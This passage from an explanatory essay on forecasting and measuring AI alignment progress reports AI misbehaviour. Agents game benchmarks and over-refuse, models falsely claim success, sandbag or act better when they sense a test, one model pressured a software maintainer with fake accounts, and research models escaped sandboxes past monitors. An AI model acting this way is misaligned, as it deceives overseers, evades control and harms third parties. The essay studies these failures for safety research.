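The researcher then compared how far each field had come after the same amount of work. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves, regular boiler inspections and much of the relevant physics. Rocketry reached the same total around 1945, when rockets could carry a bomb 200 miles. To the researcher, alignment seemed less settled than steam-engine safety had been and further along than rocketry. After reviewing recent research, the researcher guessed that the work on alignment was 10 to 20 percent done and would very likely not be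 finished before superintelligence arrives.

If 10,000 person-years is 10 to 20 percent of the job, the whole job is 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. Using the full range for work done so far gives a total of 18,000 to 270,000. On this estimate, the project could be about as large as steam-engine safety or many times larger.

People who think alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough reject this way of counting because they think most of the work so far may be useless for superintelligence, which would make the hours spent a poor guide to how much is left. The researcher acknowledges that this view is common but expects alignment to be more like nuclear or aviation safety, where engineers add precautions until the risk is low enough. Even then, calculating a percentage requires a known total, and the makers of self-driving cars found that the list of situations their cars had to handle kept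 growing.

AI labour could also make person-years a poor guide to dates. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes running 10,000 digital copies of the best and most trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed. They would do 100,000 person-years of work a year, enough to repeat all the work to date in about five weeks and do the remaining 40,000 to 90,000 person-years in 5 to 11 months. This assumes that more labour is what the field lacks, and that people can trust the copies. If the researchers are AIs, the second assumption takes for granted part of what alignment research is supposed to achieve.

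### Why experts disagree about the odds

Most recent expert estimates give the chance of disaster and no date for a solution. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models gain a good understanding of human values from their training text, and that developers can fail many times and correct their mistakes. The second argument assumes that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He considers such an advantage unlikely because new models need so much capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because their capabilities have so far grown very smoothly.

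In January 2026 Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. He had found current models more aligned than he expected, and he is optimistic about using weaker, aligned models to oversee stronger ones. The Cognitive Revolution reports that by July he no longer thought global coordination on safe AI was plausible. His hopes, and so his low estimate, now depend on aligned AI systems recognising shared ideas of what is good and defending people against unaligned ones.

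Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned but disagrees about what this implies, because people can still follow what today's models do and recognise when they misbehave. He expects the hard problems to come when models do work that people can't follow, or become good at hiding their aims.

At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger separately estimated how likely three causes of misalignment were to be catastrophic. He gave 5–10 percent to models becoming misaligned simply from learning to predict text, 10–15 percent to later training accidentally bringing out a harmful character, and 20–25 percent to training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, which might reward a model for gathering resources and power.

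By late 2025 he had lowered the first of these to 1–5 percent. The good news about current models mainly concerns this risk, which already worried him least. If the three causes are independent and the other two probabilities have not changed, the chance that at least one is catastrophic falls only from 32–43 percent to 29–39 percent.

Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thought in 2024 that alignment was solvable but that progress was slow, according to TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 2026), he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He did not claim the number was precise, and said it reflects how many basic disagreements about AI remain unsettled.

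Irving gives more of his reasons in a 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. The leading companies all plan to train models to have a good character, use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and watch closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work, but the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. Above that level, models will increasingly provide the feedback that trains their successors.

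One of Irving's examples is Sparrow, a chatbot he helped develop at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it fairly successfully to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The example shows that good behaviour in one kind of task can fail to carry over to another, though it is an anecdote about a much weaker model, and Irving allows that better models may generalise better.

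Irving and Garriga-Alonso disagree most clearly about whether developers can recover from failure. Irving points out that when an attempt to make a model more capable fails, the developers just have a weak model and try again, but a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible. Garriga-Alonso's argument is strong if progress stays gradual, because early failures will then involve systems that people can still control.

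Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks progress may soon stop being gradual. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. The two risk estimates are compatible because the first covers a single year and the second assumes full speed.

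Christiano worries that companies would find it hard to slow down even if they saw trouble, because their security is too weak to stop others from stealing the models. According to Patel, Christiano also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Several approaches together could do better. If three independent methods each had a 40 percent chance of working, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one did. But the methods may all fail for the same reason, such as people no longer understanding what the models do, and combining them would then help much less.

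Some of the disagreement is about how hard people will try, so two people could agree completely about the technical problem and still give very different odds. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation.

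The optimists have good evidence about current models, and most of the pessimists accept it. Nobody has evidence about models far beyond human ability, so estimates range from 5 to 50 percent largely because people extrapolate differently. More years of similar evidence may not narrow that range much. Irving recalls arguing with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, in 2018 or 2019 about whether good behaviour would carry over as models grew, and they still disagree. Even Amodei has put the chance that things go very badly at 25 percent.

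### Which forecasts can be resolved

| Forecast | What would settle it | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will announce a solution (1 percent) | An announcement, or none | June 30, 2027 |
| OpenAI's goal of solving superintelligence alignment | Failure is clear if nobody claims a solution; success has no agreed test | July 2027 |
| Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence | An agreed test of superintelligence, if developers do not slow down | November 2027 |
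| The London group's date for a solution | No agreed test | About 2037 |
| Alignment is 10 to 20 percent done | The total amount of work, known only if the work ends | No date |
| Irving's 50 percent chance of extinction | Extinction, or an agreed point at which the danger has passed | No date |

Christiano's forecast is the most useful of these to check because it predicts an event in the world rather than an announcement, and its deadline is only a year away. It applies only if development continues at its current pace, so a slowdown would leave it unresolved. If developers keep up that pace and no superintelligence appears by the deadline, he may still have been right to give it one chance in three.

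Forecasts of extinction are hard to score because nobody would be left to credit the people who were right. People who gave low probabilities could eventually build a good record if humanity survives, but only after the decisions their forecasts were meant to inform. Irving expects the main disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course.

According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, developers will probably also face ambiguous evidence when they have to decide whether to go ahead, with no confident agreement that anyone has solved the problem. They would then have to either take the risk or hold back a system that might have been safe.

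One way to get a clear answer is to ask experts. The London organisers suggested having a panel of 15 judge whether a proposed solution would make any advanced AI released within the next five years improve human life, assuming nobody misused the AI. The solution would pass if the panel's average confidence exceeded a threshold such as 75, 85 or 95 percent. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argues that nobody should build superintelligence at least until scientists agree that people can do so without destroying themselves.

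A panel of experts would give forecasters something to predict if somebody chose its members and threshold in advance. Forecasts would then resolve according to what the experts believed, which might be wrong. Most computer scientists expected the Exponential Time Hypothesis to be true until AI systems refuted it in October 2026.

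## Attempts to measure progress on alignment

Researchers have no agreed test for whether alignment as a whole has been solved, but they can count particular failures and check whether the counts fall. Each count is a proxy measure, a stand-in for what people care about. Researchers disagree about whether improving these counts brings them closer to solving alignment.

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues for scores in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. Alignment researchers have no agreed number to improve, whereas people who design neural networks agree on one, such as how well a network predicts text for a given amount of computing power. As a result, newcomers to alignment don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are working, and a few prominent people end up steering the field. Marks proposes a score for alignment auditing,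 the part of the field in which researchers examine a model for hidden goals and unwanted behavior.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The first group knows what the flaw is, so it can score how well the second group did.

Marks's main example comes from a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Researchers trained a model to seek high ratings from reward models, the programs that grade its answers during training. They also gave it documents claiming that these programs have odd biases, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. The model could state its goal but did not volunteer it. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the flaw. The fourth could only chat with the model, while the others could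 also study its internals and training data.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the game many times with different sets of tools. Marks wants to measure the field's progress by their success rate, so that a new auditing tool counts as an advance if it helps agents win more often across a standard set of games.

Planted flaws also let researchers estimate how many flaws an audit misses, a method software engineers call error seeding. Suppose auditors find eight of ten planted flaws and twelve that nobody planted. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those twelve are about 80 percent of the natural flaws, and about three remain. This method would give alignment researchers a rough count of remaining work, which forecasters of open-ended problems usually lack.

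The estimate is accurate only to the extent that planted flaws resemble natural ones. Marks concedes that the model in the 2025 game is less coherent than one a company would release, and that an auditor who finds one of its special training documents immediately understands most of the problem. The game was also the only high-quality test for open-ended audits when Marks wrote, so the researchers had to both tune and score their agents on it.

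Other flaws may be harder to find. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an auditing game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. AISI tried ten detection methods, but the auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from ordinary ones.

In the comments on Marks's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that bad measures are worse than none because they lead people astray. He said major scientific advances change which questions people ask, so nobody before Einstein could have devised a measure of progress toward relativity. Ngo wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and thinks improving somebody else's proxy will distract them from that.

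Marks agrees that a bad measure is worse than none, but wants critics to explain what is wrong with this one. Another commenter argues that even if auditors found every planted flaw, a new model that passed the audit could still be dangerous, because a capable misaligned model would exploit whatever the auditors had overlooked. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of safety. It matters less when researchers are comparing two tools, since a tool that can't find a planted flaw probably won't find a subtler natural one.

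### Automated researchers and ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research when they had scores to improve. It covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
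| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
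| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the scoring of a task instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents knew which benchmark scores they were trying to improve but never saw the test questions, and they could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

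The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method scores zero overall if it makes no improvement on just one of them. The best method achieved 82 percent of the possible improvement on deception but only 26 percent on sycophancy.

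For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison using Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents new situations to provoke another.

For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

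Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this contest was uneven. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the checks on general ability scored above zero. Choosing the best of many noisy results also exaggerates how good that result is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. The practical case for the agents rests more on cost, since each used about $4 of computing an hour and the humans received $150.

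A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope that it would score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the same ten failures.

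The methods may also have weakened the models' other abilities. For all ten failures, the trained model became worse at following detailed instructions. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a drop in every case is unlikely to be chance. The test of general ability could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents need a score to improve, so this approach can't help with failures that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only when a model works for days, in which case each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The results are good evidence that AI can speed up work on known, measurable failures, but they don't show how much of the alignment problem these failures make up.

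### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Chen and colleagues saw this when they scored a team of agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method achieved 70.9 percent of the possible improvement on that benchmark, which on its own would have made the problem look mostly solved. On two other benchmarks that the agents had not been working on, it achieved 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent, the negative score meaning that the model did worse than before training.

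Using several benchmarks helps because a trick that works on one may fail on another, but some tricks work on all of them. For example, a model can look safer on almost any test by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long experiment on a larger model, the highest-scoring method used this trick. Chen and colleagues were able to reject it because they had anticipated the trick and written a check for excessive refusals. The best method that passed the check scored less than half as high.

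A score may also keep rising after the improvements stop helping. On deception, Petri's rating for harmful behaviour was 7.5 out of 10 for the untrained model, 5.4 with a method from the middle of the agents' ranking, and 5.7 with the winning method. The pattern was similar for prompt injection, where most of the benefit came in the lower half of the ranking. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of these two failures, so the levelling off may not hold generally.

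### When many studies share a mistake

Benchmarks can measure whether a model resists a jailbreak, but not how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour after release. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents making this second kind of assessment could produce a convincing but false assurance of safety, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the research.

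One paper describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers estimate the chance that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own aim. In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but they may all depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave.

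Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a 50 percent chance that the next model is scheming, and that a study gives a reassuring result 80 percent of the time for a safe model and 40 percent of the time for a scheming one. Ten independent reassuring results lower the chance of scheming to 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the theory behind all the studies is wrong, in which case each study would give a reassuring result 80 percent of the time whether the model was safe or not. The same ten results then leave a 9 percent chance of scheming, and a hundred more reassuring studies based on that theory would barely lower it.

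Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and there are three further reasons:

- Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
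- Agents can write so much that reviewers have to hurry.

Scientists usually correct shared mistakes because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. In alignment, researchers might discover a shared mistake when a dangerous model is released.

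Bowkis and colleagues describe what could go wrong but do not estimate how often it would. They propose experiments that could help, such as having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. This auditing game, for research instead of models, could show how often reviewers miss errors of a known kind, though natural errors might again be harder to find than planted ones.

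The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument, and they chose their tasks partly because benchmarks can measure whether a fix worked without relying on a person's impression. But someone still has to judge what ten improved benchmarks imply about a more capable model, and this is the judgement Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

### Misbehaviour rates of current models

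Developers and governments also measure how often existing models misbehave. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on Anthropic's tests of its Mythos models in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to contain a model. Anthropic had weakened the sandbox to see whether the models would use files or login details from outside it.

| Model | Behaviour | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks | 45% |
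| GPT-5.5 | Falsely said it had completed an impossible coding task | 29% |
| Mythos 5 | Used files or login details from outside the sandbox | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | The same | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | The same | 3.1% |

Bowkis and colleagues took the figures for impossible tasks from the developers' own reports. None of these figures measures the rate of misbehavior in ordinary use, because the testers designed the situations to provoke it. The sandbox figures are more useful for comparison because all three models took the same kind of test. A fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is a large improvement on that test.

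A more alarming figure came from a test of hacking ability rather than alignment. In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network, and had left internet access on, as was its normal practice then. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm. A sample of 43 runs is small, and the result is compatible with a true rate from about 11 to 35 percent.

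Measured rates can also be too low because testers miss some misbehaviour. AISI describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may overlook cases. One model that AISI tested tried to cheat on a task that a set-up error had made impossible. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, and set off a security alert.

### Evaluation awareness

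Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. If a model behaves better when it expects a test, its measured misbehaviour rate will be lower than its rate in real use. Developers can't fix this by running more tests of the same kind.

Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

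A clean test record could be much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure would normally show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and only the other 40 reveal how it behaves when it has no such suspicion, the limit rises to 7.5 percent. That is the worst case, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would.

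*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and another model judges whether awareness of the test influenced something the tested model chose to do. The judge found such influence in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the influence made behaviour better or worse, or by how much, and cheema asks it to measure this.

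These figures indicate how much of the improvement in the sandbox could have come from awareness of being tested. Suppose Mythos 5.2 misused outside files in 39 percent of scenarios, as Mythos 5 did, except that it behaved perfectly whenever awareness of a test affected its choices. To produce the measured 3.1 percent, awareness would have to affect its choices in 92 percent of scenarios. If awareness affected its choices in 43 percent, the misuse rate would fall only to about 22 percent, so awareness would explain a little under half of the improvement. This is only a rough check because the numbers come from different tests, but it suggests that much of the improvement is real, unless awareness affected the model's choices far more often in the sandbox than in Anthropic's audits.

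An experiment can measure the effect directly by varying whether the model is told that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with two of Anthropic's Fable models on a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The result is tentative and covers one task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws, although it almost never cheated in most of the environments peralice had built to tempt models.

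Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, which is a reason not to dismiss the attacks as harmless role-play. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model says about simulations.

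According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both studied the incident and agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, which could be due to better training or better recognition of tests. Since two organisations with access to the model could not settle this, outsiders can't settle it from a falling misbehaviour rate alone.

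### Safetywashing

An older worry was that safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested this by combining each model's scores on capability benchmarks into one number, then checking how closely safety scores correlated with that number across dozens of language models. Many correlated strongly, including scores on a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, so a company could present a merely more capable model as an advance in safety. Other safety scores did not improve with capability, and more capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge.

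A safety benchmark can correlate closely with general capability and still be valid, because a model that knows more may really mislead people less often. But if the score would have risen without safety research, the rise isn't evidence that the research is working.

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself before and after training. General ability stayed about the same or fell slightly, so greater capability can't explain the better safety scores. The sandbox results also don't fit the idea that safety scores simply follow capability, since the highly capable Mythos 5 did much worse than Opus 5.5.

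More capable models may now also get better safety scores because they are better at recognising when they are being tested. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Nobody had trained them to be safer, so the improvement probably came from knowing more about tests.

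### Whether degrees of alignment are measurable at all

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment for sufficiently complex goals, even in principle. Developers train AI systems on proxies because they can't write down the true goal. To measure misalignment, they would have to measure the gap between the proxy and the goal, but if they could do that, they could use the measurement to build a better proxy. LaCroix concludes that measuring alignment would require the specification of the goal that developers lack. The argument doesn't apply to simple, well-specified tasks.

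The weak step is the assumption that any reliable measurement can become a good training target. Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt this. The hidden benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study were informative partly because the agents were not optimising for them. Other measurements are too slow, expensive or harmful to train on. For example, Waymo can count injury crashes per million miles, but it couldn't train a car on that measure without letting it injure thousands of people.

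The argument would also rule out measuring health or intelligence. Nobody has a complete formal definition of either, yet doctors and psychologists measure aspects of both well enough to make useful comparisons. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) compares alignment with the traits that psychologists infer from indirect signs. The comparison is imperfect, because developers retrain AI systems and the systems' behaviour can vary greatly with the setting. But these are practical difficulties, and researchers can study how large they are. LaCroix also calls alignment a matter of degree, which would mean little if nobody could ever tell that one system was more aligned than another.

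People want different things from AI systems, so a change can make a model more aligned for its developer and less aligned for someone it affects. If one model does better than another on every type of failure and for every group, people can rank the two without agreeing on values. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much each type of failure and each group counts in order to produce a single score. A claim that alignment is some percentage complete depends on such a decision, even if every measurement behind it is accurate.

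### Known failures and unknown ones

The available measurements differ in how much they reveal about failures that nobody has listed yet.

| Measurement | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| A benchmark that developers optimise for | One known failure, in one format |
| A hidden benchmark | A known failure in a new setting |
| Misbehaviour in a sandbox | Known failures, in a setting the model may recognise as a test |
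| Success in auditing games | The ability to find unlisted flaws, if planted flaws resemble natural ones |
| Failures found after release | Unlisted failures in real use, if somebody notices them |

The first three can support trend forecasts, such as one of next year's sandbox rate, but not a completion forecast.

Auditing games and failures found after release are closer to the goal, and researchers could combine them. Marks suggests giving auditors an already released model and checking whether they find the problems its users found, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues propose a forecasting version, in which an AI system uses what people knew about one generation of models to predict new failures in the next.

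Either method would give alignment researchers a number they need, the share of failures seen after release that people had found or predicted beforehand. If that share rose over several generations of models, that would be evidence that researchers were learning what to look for as well as fixing what they had already seen. The share would still leave out any failure that a model hid from both testers and users.

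## Bounding alignment by claims, limits and release conditions

Even without a test for alignment as a whole, people can test a narrower claim about one AI system, much as Waymo measured safety only on the streets where its cars drive. A developer narrows a claim about an AI agent by naming the exact system, its intended use, the harm in question, and how often that harm is tolerable.

People can agree in advance on what evidence would support the claim "Version 12 of our coding agent, working only on our test servers, deletes files its user wanted to keep less than once in ten million actions." That brings it much closer to having a stopping rule than "Our coding agent is aligned," which has none.

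Company policies often name a harm but are vague about what rate of it is tolerable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of certain dangerous abilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Two careful people could study the same safeguards and disagree about whether the safeguards meet that standard.

### A safety case for one training run

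A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star." It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score.

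The following case is for one such run, in which a model practises searching for information inside a sealed network. The case and its probabilities are invented, but the safeguards are similar to OpenAI's. The main claim is that the model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging or stealing from a computer system outside the company during the run. Three sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
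|---|---|---|
| The model is very unlikely to get out of the network | Strong models try to break through the isolation and fail | A way out that nobody tested |
| If it gets out, a monitor notices within minutes | Staged escapes, with detection times | A model that can hide what it is doing |
| People then stop it before it does damage | Drills that time the whole response | Staff who hesitate, or damage that takes seconds |

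Suppose the model has a 1 in 50 chance of escaping, the monitor misses 1 escape in 50, and people respond too slowly to 1 alert in 10. The chance of an escape that nobody stops in time is then about 1 in 420, which is too high. If practice reduces slow responses to 1 alert in 100, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,700, and the claim holds.

This calculation depends on how often the monitor misses a model that has escaped. A model capable enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitor misses 1 escape in 5 for that reason, the chance of an unstopped escape rises to about 1 in 240, even with the faster response.

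A real escape tested all three sub-claims on September 20, 2026. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that an OpenAI agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that matches website names to network addresses. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work.

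The isolation failed, the monitor worked, and people responded slowly. The main claim would still have held, but only because the agent used its connection for something fairly harmless.

OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That figure is good evidence of how fast the equipment works, but it excludes the time people take to give the order. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a 30-minute limit for the most serious alerts, after which staff should pause the activity unless they are sure the alarm is false. If this alert was in that category, staff took roughly five times as long as the rule allowed.

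Writing out a safety case helps a developer see which part to repair, but it does not guarantee that the developer has thought of every way the case could fail. In an earlier escape, in July, an OpenAI model reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software components. Both times, the model got out through a supporting service, and the next escape could be through one that nobody has listed.

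### Thirty million trials

Some claims are about a rate, which tests can measure directly. A developer needs about 30 million failure-free trials to show with 95 percent confidence that the serious-failure rate is below one in ten million actions, by the rule of three (3 ÷ 0.0000001). If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47 million trials in total, and if two fail, about 63 million.

Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would have needed more than a decade to drive far enough for a comparable test. AI agents are much quicker to test. If each action takes a minute, 10,000 copies of an agent can perform 30 million actions in 50 hours.

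But the calculation holds only if the trials are independent and represent real use, the system doesn't change, and someone notices every failure. AI agents can violate each of these conditions, as in these invented examples.

| Condition | How it might fail | Failure rate still possible after 30 million clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| The trials are independent | 1,000 copies try each of 30,000 tasks, and all copies behave alike | 1 in 10,000 |
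| The trials represent real use | The test omits a situation that makes up 1 in 100,000 real actions, and the agent fails in a tenth of those | 1 in 1 million |
| The system stays the same | The developer updates the model after 29 million trials | 1 in 330,000 |
| The model behaves as it would in real use | It recognises 96 percent of the trials as tests and behaves well in them | 1 in 400,000 |
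| Somebody notices every failure | The monitor misses half of them | 1 in 5 million |

More trials of the same kind help with some of these problems but not all. Doubling the number of trials compensates for a monitor that misses half of all failures. But if the test omits a dangerous situation, no number of extra trials will reveal it. Extra trials also won't help if a model detects every test and misbehaves only in real use.

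Failures are also worse when copies err together. If a hundred copies make the same mistake in the same minute, they may do all their damage before anyone can notice and correct the cause, whereas people would have time to do so if a hundred separate mistakes were spread over a year.

The tolerable rate depends on how much people use the system. If a company expects its agents to take N actions and wants no more than E serious failures on average, it needs about 3N/E clean trials. For a billion actions and roughly a one-in-ten chance of any serious failure, that is 30 billion trials, thirty times the number of actions the company expects the agents to take in use. Testing alone is therefore impractical for a harm that must not happen even once, and the developer needs some other reason to think the harm can't happen.

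One such reason is that the model lacks the necessary ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without. If the model doesn't help them, there is less need to know whether it would try to. But developers can use this argument only until a model gains the ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classifies Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. The case that Astra is safe to use therefore has to rest on its safeguards and its behaviour.

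### Waiting for a date or for a condition

A developer who lacks the evidence for a claim can wait a fixed time or wait until the evidence is good enough. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait. Before using any version of a new model for work other than safety testing, the developer would file a short digital fingerprint of it with an auditor and then wait a minimum number of days, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90. The fingerprint would prevent the developer from testing one version and using another.

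Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. Using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

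If a company must wait 60 days before release, anyone can check whether the time has passed, and a company under pressure can't easily reinterpret the number. But the wait ends on day 60 even if the tests have gone badly. A condition such as "no unexplained escape attempts in 30 million actions" avoids this problem, though it makes the end date unpredictable.

Predicting when a developer will meet a release condition has the usual difficulties of a completion forecast. But safety doesn't depend on the forecast being right, because if the evidence is late, the release is late too. An unexpected delay costs the company money, which gives it a reason to weaken the condition. The leaders of the Human Genome Project met their deadline by defining "complete" narrowly. That did little harm, but a narrow definition of "safe" could do a great deal. The condition would be harder to weaken if there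 were also a minimum wait and someone outside the company judged whether the condition had been met.

### OpenAI's reviews and pauses

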